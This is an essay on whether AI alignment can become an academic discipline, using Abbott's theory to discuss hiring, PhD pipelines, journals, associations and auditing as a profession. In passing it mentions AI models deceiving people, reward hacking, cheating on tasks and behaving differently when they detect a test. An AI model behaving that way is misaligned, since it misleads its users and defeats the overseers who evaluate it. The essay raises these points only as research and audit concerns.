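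The list is a rough guide. It still places the mathematician Daniel Murfet at the University of Melbourne, though he has left for Timaeus, a nonprofit. It also defines alignment broadly, with separate groups for topics such as interpretability and machine learning security. Many of the people on it would probably call themselves machine learning or language researchers first. Most of the 58 are computer scientists, but the list includes a physicist, Max Tegmark at MIT, and a philosopher, Ben Levinstein at the University of Illinois.

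Britain has come closer to having doctoral programs named after the field. The national research funder pays for centers for doctoral training, which admit a group of PhD students each year and teach them shared courses. King's College London and Imperial opened one in safe and trusted AI in 2019. The University of York opened one in 2024 on the safety of autonomous systems, such as robots and self-driving vehicles.

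These centers partly solve the problem of the lone supervisor, because students have classmates and several professors with related interests. But the centers use "safe" broadly. The London center has focused on systems that reason with explicit rules and models, which are easier to check than the large neural networks most alignment researchers worry about. Its students also belong to ordinary computing departments and can apply for computer science jobs, much as students at American population centers apply for jobs in sociology.

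### Which departments employ the professors

The Alignment Journal, which began inviting papers in 2026, has recruited editors and advisers from across the field. The table lists the university posts of six of them.

| Name | University post | Also works for |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science, MIT | |
| Vincent Conitzer | Professor of computer science, Carnegie Mellon | |
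| Benjamin Van Roy | Professor of electrical engineering and of management science and engineering, Stanford | Google DeepMind |
| Andrew Saxe | Professor of theoretical neuroscience and machine learning, University College London | |
| Tim Rudner | Assistant professor of statistical sciences (status-only), Toronto | Vijil |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Professor of mathematics, Toronto | OpenAI |

None of them is a professor of alignment, though Hadfield-Menell leads a research group with "alignment" in its name. Most also had to meet the standards of different disciplines to get their posts. Tsimerman won a Fields Medal for work in arithmetic geometry and only recently turned to the risks of AI. Rudner's "status-only" post is for people whose main employment is elsewhere.

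Journal editors are unusually senior and well connected, so these six are a poor sample of people who work on alignment at universities. Their titles also don't show how the universities advertised the posts. A department may advertise for someone who works on AI safety, which would show some demand for alignment researchers, and then appoint her as an assistant professor of computer science.

One reader of the account of the Harvard course worried that the people most concerned about AI safety rarely get to teach such courses because of how computer science departments select professors. The reader gave no evidence, but the claim is plausible, since candidates have to impress professors who mostly work on other things, and it is risky to rely on research those professors consider speculative.

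The University of Alabama's law school offers an example of an existing discipline training people in a new subject. In April 2026 it advertised for its first AI Risk Governance Fellow on the job board of ISACA, an association for people who audit and manage information systems. The fellow would teach, organize events on law and AI safety, and research questions such as who is liable when an AI system causes harm. The one-year contract may be extended for a second year but cannot lead to tenure at Alabama.

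According to its advertisement, the fellowship prepares people for entry-level tenure-track law posts while "helping to establish and define a new field of legal scholarship". These aims are compatible up to a point. A law school with a vacancy in torts, the law of injuries and compensation, might be glad to hire someone who has written about injuries caused by AI. She could spend her career on that subject, but the school would have hired her to teach torts, and when she left it could replace her with someone who writes about car accidents.

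This arrangement makes sense for the fellow, since a professorship in AI risk would be hard to find. Candidates need a law degree or an equivalent, such as a PhD in a related field, so she also starts with a credential that other employers recognize.

### A journal for alignment

Alignment researchers mostly publish at machine learning conferences, as preprints or online. The founders of the Alignment Journal argued in *An alignment journal coming soon* that this system serves foundational research poorly. They planned to pay reviewers, name them, and have them write summaries to help readers judge each paper.

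The journal began with invited papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. It has an unusually demanding rule that a paper's main claim must remain significant even if the reader forgets about any particular model, dataset or benchmark. A proof that no training method of a certain kind can prevent deception would qualify, but a test showing that one company's latest chatbot sometimes deceives people would qualify only if it helped establish something more general.

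This rule favors the abstract, portable knowledge that Abbott thinks disciplines have and problem-based fields tend to lack. But it excludes much of what alignment researchers do. The editors plan to reject new benchmarks, most tests of particular models, and interpretability papers that only describe what is inside one model. They are unlikely to consider papers on AI governance for now. The journal therefore covers the theoretical part of alignment much better than the experimental part, where many fellows and company researchers work.

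The Alignment Journal may also have trouble attracting young researchers who want to be professors. An author who publishes a paper there can't publish the same work at a conference. Computer science hiring committees already know how much weight to give a paper from a leading machine learning conference, but nobody knows yet how much a paper in the journal will count. The journal will consider greatly expanded versions of conference papers, which should help with submissions, but authors who take that route would still rely on machine learning conferences for the credential that gets them hired.

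No university department supports the journal. It operates within a nonprofit that also runs a research fellowship, and a fund that pools money from several donors paid for the journal's first year. The founders expect the journal to become an independent nonprofit eventually.

### The association and the divide between safety and ethics

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) grew out of a committee that Stuart Russell, the founder of Berkeley's alignment center, began chairing in May 2024. It became a nonprofit that November and now has more than 2,000 members, according to the CDAC Network, an IASEAI affiliate. IASEAI held its second conference in Paris from February 24 to 26, 2026 (DFKI's *IASEAI2026 conference interdisciplinary collaboration for safe and trustworthy AI* (2026)). More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended (Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated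 AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026)).

These numbers are impressive for such a young association, but IASEAI's members don't share a job market as sociologists do. Most members of a sociological association trained in sociology, and many want to know which sociology departments are hiring. IASEAI's council includes people from technology companies, research institutes and a children's safety group, as well as the head of the CDAC Network, which works on humanitarian communication. The association's work covers community, research, policy and education. This breadth may help it influence governments more easily than an association of professors could.

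People who work on AI safety may not share much research with people who work on AI ethics, which covers problems such as biased software and unaccountable decisions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined whether the two groups write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to select the 6,442 that dealt with either subject. They classified authors as working only on safety, only on ethics or on both, and analyzed collaborations among those with at least two papers.

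The study reports that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, but that figure depends on which authors were counted. The study also gives separate figures of 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. The three numbers fit together exactly if the calculation left out the mixed authors, who made up 51 percent of everyone with at least two papers. Specialists, then, do mostly work within their own field, but they are only about half of the people who publish repeatedly on these subjects.

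The mixed group may overstate how much safety and ethics research overlap, because a few words can put someone in it. A safety researcher who discusses fairness in one paper could count as mixed even if she has never worked with an ethics researcher. Still, the divide is not very sharp when half the regular authors fall somewhere in the middle.

Many authors also seem to work in the field only briefly. Of the 20,690 people who wrote at least one of the papers, 78 percent wrote only one. Some were probably students who left research, and others had further papers at conferences the study didn't include. But the figure is consistent with a field in which many computer scientists write an occasional safety paper and far fewer make a career of it. The count of full-time technical safety staff in 2025 was only about 600, although 9,634 of the people in this study had written about safety and not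 ethics.

Alignment's boundary with the rest of machine learning matters more for its standing as a discipline. Alignment would look more like a separate field if its researchers mostly wrote papers with each other rather than with other machine learning researchers. Roytburg and Miller's study can't show whether they do, because they removed the other 96,000 or so papers before analyzing who worked with whom.

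## What does Abbott's argument predict for alignment, and how well does it apply?

Abbott did not write about AI alignment, so any prediction about it is an inference from his argument. The argument implies that a field without departments would tend to lose its most useful techniques to older disciplines, keep its more speculative questions in nonprofits and centers, and depend heavily on its funders. Most of what had happened by late 2026 fits these predictions, though much of it would also be expected of any young field. The argument applies less well to timing, because disciplines take decades to build and AI is changing much faster.

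### Four predictions

The table gives four predictions that follow from Abbott's account of fields without departments, with signs that would count for and against each.

| Prediction | Sign that it is right | Sign that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and computer security absorb the technical work | Engineers use alignment techniques as ordinary tools | Universities hire for these techniques separately from machine learning |
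| Conceptual work stays between departments | It appears mainly in preprints, blogs and journals run by nonprofits | Many universities create permanent posts for it |
| A few employers and funders set the field's standards and hold its memory | A line of research shrinks or moves when one company changes its plans | Many independent employers rely on a shared curriculum or qualification |
| Universities hire alignment PhDs under older labels | Professors' titles name computer science, statistics or philosophy | Universities advertise for professors of alignment and hire each other's graduates |

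Training from human feedback is the clearest case of absorption. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which looked better. They wanted a way to give an AI system a goal that nobody could write down as a formula, a central problem in alignment. Companies now use later versions of this method to train their chatbots. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces it as a tool for deploying machine learning systems and traces its roots to economics, philosophy and control theory. Manning, a technical publisher, likewise presents the method as one stage of ordinary post-training. Lambert's book covers a family of methods called "direct alignment algorithms", but "alignment" there means little more than fitting a model to people's stated preferences.

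Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The new name fits the prediction, because security already has employers, degrees and government budgets. However, the name is weak evidence about the institute's research. The institute kept studying alignment, started a fund for outside alignment researchers later that year, and was the largest employer in the September 2025 count of technical safety staff.

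Conceptual work includes questions such as what it means for an AI system to have a goal, or whether any training method could rule out deception. The evidence that this work stays between departments comes mostly from where people publish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. Their ethics sample was all 1,775 papers from two conferences that began in 2018. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety, so they assembled 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They also note that new safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts.

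This is also true of experimental safety research, so it is weak evidence about conceptual work in particular. Having its own conference wouldn't necessarily lead a field to have its own departments. AI ethics has had two conferences for years, and its researchers still work in other disciplines' departments.

A combined field of AI safety and ethics might have a better chance. Jacobs argues that broad subjects spread to more campuses than narrow ones, and nearly every college could use courses on how to make AI safe and fair. But safety and ethics researchers would have to want to share a department. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and classified 95.4 percent as disengaged. Only 59 papers seriously tried to connect the two.

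The evidence on standards and memory is mixed. OpenAI's closure of its Superalignment team showed how much one employer's decision can matter, but similar research continued at Anthropic. Memory may be the bigger problem, because a PhD student's failed experiments often end up in a public dissertation, while a company researcher's may stay in internal documents.

The prediction about older labels has the most support so far, because professors who work on alignment hold posts in computer science, statistics, mathematics and similar fields. It was also the easiest to get right. Computer science had no departments at first either, and someone in 1955 could have made all four predictions about it with some success.

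A better test will come over the next ten or fifteen years. The most informative early sign would be a department that loses an alignment researcher to another university and then advertises for a replacement in the same field. That would show the department wanted the specialty as well as the person.

### Can alignment professors replace themselves?

The reproduction ratio is N × p × s, where N is the number of PhDs a professor trains over a career, p is the share of them who become professors, and s is the share of those professors who stay in the field. There are no departments of alignment, so if staying in the field means joining one, s is zero and so is the ratio.

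A looser definition is more useful here. It counts a professor in any department as staying in the field if she still studies alignment and supervises PhD students in it. Nobody has measured the three inputs for alignment, but figures for computing as a whole give a rough range.

The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, surveys its members every year. Its *Doctoral Programs* reports that the median program awarded about 0.45 PhDs per tenure-track professor in 2025. At that rate, a professor would train about nine PhDs over a twenty-year career, close to the eight that Roy and colleagues' figures imply for computer science. An alignment professor who left for a company after ten years would train only about 4.5.

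The same data give a rough upper bound on p. Of the new computing PhDs from American universities whose jobs were known, 32.2 percent went into academia and 61.7 percent into industry. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives almost identical figures for new AI PhDs. The academic jobs include postdocs and teaching posts, and many of the people who take them will never get a tenure-track job.

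Hiring figures suggest a much lower value. In the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, departments reported filling 303 assistant professorships in 2025. About 55 percent of the new assistant professors whose previous jobs were known came straight from a PhD or a postdoc, or about 165 people if the same share holds for the rest. Departments in the survey awarded 2,198 PhDs that year, so there were enough first professorships for roughly 8 percent of the graduates. The survey leaves out colleges without doctoral programs, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

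The value of s is mostly guesswork. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore found that most professors hired from another field keep their research topics, which suggests a value as high as 0.8. It could be as low as 0.3 if new professors drift toward work that impresses the colleagues who vote on their tenure.

| Assumptions | N | p | s | Reproduction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All low | 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.11 |
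| All high | 9 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 2.30 |
| High, but professors leave early | 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| High, but few PhDs become professors | 9 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| High, but few keep working on alignment | 9 | 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.86 |

The share of PhDs who become professors matters most. Lowering that share alone to 8 percent cuts the ratio from 2.30 to 0.58, whereas the ratio stays above one even if every professor leaves after ten years. If the other two inputs are high, the ratio reaches one, and the field replaces its professors, when about 14 percent of alignment PhDs get professorships. That is possible, but well above 8 percent.

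If the 58 potential alignment supervisors on the list trained students at the typical rate, and all those students worked on alignment, they would produce about 26 PhDs a year. Under the low assumptions, two of the 26 would become professors, and fewer than one of those two would stay in alignment, while about six of the 58 supervisors would leave each year. Under the high assumptions, nearly seven of the 26 would become alignment professors, and about three supervisors would leave each year.

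The low assumption about careers is probably too pessimistic. Only 7.5 percent of the faculty who left computing departments in 2025 went to industry, although alignment researchers may get unusually tempting offers. Universities could raise p by creating more posts, but they would also have to fill them. In 2025 they tried to fill 388 assistant professorships and failed with 85. Across all kinds of posts, the most common reason for failure was that candidates turned down offers.

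A low ratio threatens the supply of people who can supervise PhDs and whose jobs don't depend on an AI company, but it wouldn't stop the field from growing. By the projection in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, about as many people would finish fellowships in 2026 as earned computing PhDs in the association's survey, and few of those fellows need a professor to train them in alignment.

### Hundreds of departments and a handful of companies

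Abbott's theory is about American universities, and most alignment researchers don't work at one. Someone who plans to join Google DeepMind need not fear the fate of graduates from Northfield's Department of Urban Problems. Employers outside universities also gave computer science and demography considerable security, so alignment might not need an academic job market.

But alignment has very few large employers. In the 2025 count, the five largest employed about 30 percent of the technical staff. Sociology would be that concentrated if five departments employed about 600 of the 1,995 sociology professors in the hiring data. Only a few companies let researchers work directly on the most capable models, so for some kinds of research there are even fewer employers to choose from.

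These companies also face similar pressures because they compete for the same customers. A research program that one company finds too slow may look too slow to the others, whereas a history department in Texas has no particular reason to drop medieval history because one in Iowa did. Competition protects researchers only when the companies disagree about which work to fund.

Demographers can count on the census for work, but no comparable rule requires anyone to employ alignment researchers. Philanthropy offers some protection, though much of the money comes from one foundation.

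### When reabsorption is a success

Abbott's theory is about how fields survive, but people who work on alignment mostly care whether AI systems are safe. If every machine learning engineer learned to prevent reward hacking as a matter of course, alignment could disappear as a field without much loss. Something similar happened to the psychologists' ideas that economists took up as behavioral economics.

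Whether this would be good depends on which parts of the work machine learning researchers continue. They adopted training on human feedback because it made chatbots much more useful. But the method relies on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, and alignment researchers have long worried about what happens when people can't. Someone checking a thousand-page proof or a large program may reward whatever looks right.

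Companies also have commercial reasons to work on that problem, since customers will eventually stop paying for software that only looks right. Research that could show a profitable model to be unsafe is the least secure. A machine learning department would probably find it interesting, but a company might choose not to fund it or might keep the results private. Absorption by universities would therefore be less worrying than absorption by companies' product teams, though Abbott's theory treats both as the end of a separate field.

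### Decades to build a discipline, perhaps years to use it

A student who starts a six-year PhD in 2027 will finish in 2033. If her wait for a tenure-track post is then as long as the average for professors who stay in one field, she will get one in about 2038 and tenure around 2044. Many alignment researchers expect AI systems much more capable than people well before then. If they are right, a discipline that begins training its first generation now will be established too late to help solve the problem it was meant for.

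This objection is strong against relying on new PhDs, but weaker against hiring professors. New fields have always recruited their first professors from older ones. A university that wanted ten alignment professors could try to hire them from companies, nonprofits and other departments within two or three years. But building a job market that sustains itself takes decades. The forecasts could also be wrong, and if alignment is still unsolved in the 2040s, a field that never prepared for them will be in trouble.

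AI could also change who does the research. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) describes language models that can produce a decent mathematical result within an hour with little or no human help. Much alignment research consists of writing code, running experiments and analyzing the results, which AI systems can increasingly do as well. If they end up doing most of it, the field may never need hundreds of professors, and a theory about academic careers will explain little about how the research gets done.

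But people would still have to decide which results to trust. A computer can't yet check whether an experiment shows that a model is honest the way it can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, and the AI system that designed the experiment might have the same faults as the model it was testing. A company could use its own models to check each other, but someone outside the company should be able to say that the checks weren't good enough. This is a reason to want some independent experts, though perhaps not many.

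AI may also weaken the excuse that a discipline gives scholars for not reading research outside it. An economist who studies marriage can now ask a language model to find the relevant anthropology and explain it in economists' terms. But this doesn't give any department a reason to hire an anthropologist.

### Are departmental job markets weakening?

Mathematics is an early example of how AI might affect an established discipline. In 2026, AI systems solved a series of prominent open problems. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, conducted between September 17 and October 8. About 85 percent were graduate students, and most worked in pure mathematics.

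In the survey, 69.9 percent of respondents said the chance that they would stay in academic mathematics had fallen over the past couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3 percent expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

The 70 percent figure counts anyone whose estimate fell, even from 80 to 75 percent, so it isn't the share of young mathematicians who plan to leave. The three researchers, all MIT mathematicians, call the survey an informal temperature check. They asked colleagues to share it by email and group chat, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. But almost everyone answered before October 6, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems, so the mood may have worsened since.

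Even a large exodus of PhDs need not hurt mathematics departments much, because they already have far more applicants than posts. Losing posts would do more damage. One respondent imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and a $40,000-a-year postdoc, and did not trust administrators to choose well. The survey can't show how many administrators think this way. Another respondent thought it equally plausible that universities would need more mathematicians to keep up with AI.

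Some comments raise a problem that Abbott did not consider. Mathematics departments judge candidates mostly by their papers. If a student can produce a dozen papers with an AI system, a hiring committee can learn much less from a list of publications. One respondent feared that jobs would go to people who turn out dozens of papers they don't fully understand.

Etingof and Gerovitch, also at MIT, propose that departments rely more on talks, discussions, oral examinations and collaborative work. This would make academic hiring more like hiring in alignment, and would put candidates who don't know the right people at the same disadvantage.

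Computer science matters more directly to alignment, since its departments employ most of the professors who work on it. According to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, new enrollments in computer science fell by 12.9 percent at the bachelor's level and 15 percent at the doctoral level. The number of tenure-track professors also fell at every rank, with assistant professors down 6.6 percent.

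This looks more like a pause than a collapse. Departments still had 20 percent more assistant professors than in 2020, and they planned to add more the following year. New bachelor's majors across all computing fields rose by 1.2 percent, so some students may have moved from computer science to related subjects. At the University of California, the number of computer science majors fell by 6 percent in 2025. GovTech reports that San Diego was the only campus to avoid the decline and the only one with an AI major.

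Universities as a whole have been moving away from tenure for much longer. The AAUP found that 31.8 percent of American faculty had full-time tenured or tenure-track posts in fall 2023, compared with 53.1 percent in 1987. However, Higher Ed Dive reports that the number of tenure-track faculty rose 7 percent in 2025, the largest increase since at least 2016.

If academic jobs become less attractive, alignment might gain people. One mathematician in the survey was considering a move into AI safety. But anyone who made that move would be leaving the kind of job in which a researcher can disagree with an employer for thirty years, and few alignment jobs offer that.

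### Professions as another route to stability

Experts can also become hard to replace by winning jurisdiction, or recognized control over a kind of work, even without strong academic departments. In *The System of Professions*, Abbott divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. A doctor identifies what is wrong, reasons about what would help, and prescribes a treatment. Occupations may compete for the same problems, and one can take control from another. In one of his case studies, psychiatrists and psychotherapists take over from the clergy in handling Americans' personal problems.

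An alignment auditor's job could fit this pattern. She would test whether a model cheats on its tasks or behaves differently when it detects a test, infer how it would behave in untested situations, and recommend retraining it, restricting it or not releasing it.

Occupations can claim jurisdiction over work in the workplace, before the public or in law. Alignment researchers already have some standing in the workplace, because several companies ask their safety teams to assess new models before release. But most of these teams can only advise, and a company can take back any authority it gives them, which makes jurisdiction in the workplace less durable than jurisdiction in law.

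Financial auditing is an example. American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to have an independent accountant audit their accounts, and states license certified public accountants. A company can change auditors, but it can't go without one. Candidates normally have to take accounting courses to get a license, so the profession's control over the work has helped give accounting departments a secure place in universities. An alignment license could do the same for alignment if the law required formal training.

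The law could just as easily require the work without requiring that experts do it, as happened in bioethics. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them for weaknesses, but it doesn't reserve this work for people with training in alignment. Security companies, accounting firms and lawyers can offer to do it, and ISACA, the association for information systems auditors, already has a credential in AI auditing. These groups have clients and professional bodies, which alignment researchers mostly lack.

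Alignment also lacks a reliable treatment, and in some respects a reliable diagnosis. Accountants have detailed standards for correct accounts, but nobody has a test that can show a very capable model is aligned. Licensing people to apply today's tests could give the public false confidence, and a profession that earned its living from those tests might be slow to replace them.

Auditors also aren't always independent of the companies they audit. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts in the years before Enron collapsed in 2001, while earning tens of millions of dollars a year from it. An AI auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits would face the same conflict of interest. A government could reduce this conflict by assigning auditors or paying them from a levy on AI companies.

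A profession would still need universities or something like them. Abbott thinks professions hold off rivals with abstract knowledge, which lets them take on new problems and explain why their methods work. An auditor who only knows how to run this year's tests would be easy to replace with a cheaper auditor or with software. But the professional route suits alignment's timetable better than the academic route does, because a legislature can create a requirement in a few years.

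### Should universities create alignment departments?

Independence is probably the best reason to create alignment departments. A tenured professor could publish evidence that a company's safety claims were wrong and keep her job. An employee of that company might not be able to, and a nonprofit researcher might need the company's permission to study the model. Tenure would leave professors much freer than most people in the field, though it would not remove every conflict of interest, since AI companies also give universities grants and computing power.

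Departments would also suit long projects, such as a theory that might take ten years to work out. They could train PhD students properly, with several supervisors and shared courses. That would help with the shortage of people who can direct research, though only after five years or more.

But departments tend to hire people like their current members. Alignment has drawn on physicists, philosophers and self-taught programmers, some of whom would struggle to be hired by a committee that expected a PhD in alignment. Researchers also disagree about what the main problems are, yet a department founded in 2027 would have to choose a curriculum, and its graduates might still be teaching it in 2050.

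Access to models is a more immediate difficulty. University researchers can examine the internal workings of models whose weights companies publish, but they usually can't do this with the most capable models or see how those models were trained. Research on weaker models can still be useful, particularly work on theory and new testing methods, but a department might spend years studying failures that the newest systems no longer have. Access agreements with companies would help, provided the companies couldn't withdraw access from researchers who published unfavorable results.

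Money may be less of an obstacle to creating alignment departments than staffing. The Whitaker Foundation spent very roughly $12 million for each new biomedical engineering department, so fifty departments at that price would cost about $600 million before adjusting for inflation. Grantmakers in AI safety already give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It would be much harder to find enough senior researchers for fifty departments without emptying the organizations where they work now.

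Universities may do more alignment research without creating new departments. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* argues that their share will grow because most research talent is in academia and funders find it normal to support academic work.

For the next decade, permanent posts in existing departments seem more promising than departments of alignment. They would offer most of the independence that a department would, and a computer science department could start hiring at once. On Abbott's argument, the main risk is that the department will give the post to another specialty when its first holder leaves. An endowment that pays only for a professor who works on alignment would largely prevent this. Conceptual researchers would still have to convince colleagues who may prefer experiments, so some of these posts should probably go to philosophy and mathematics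 departments.
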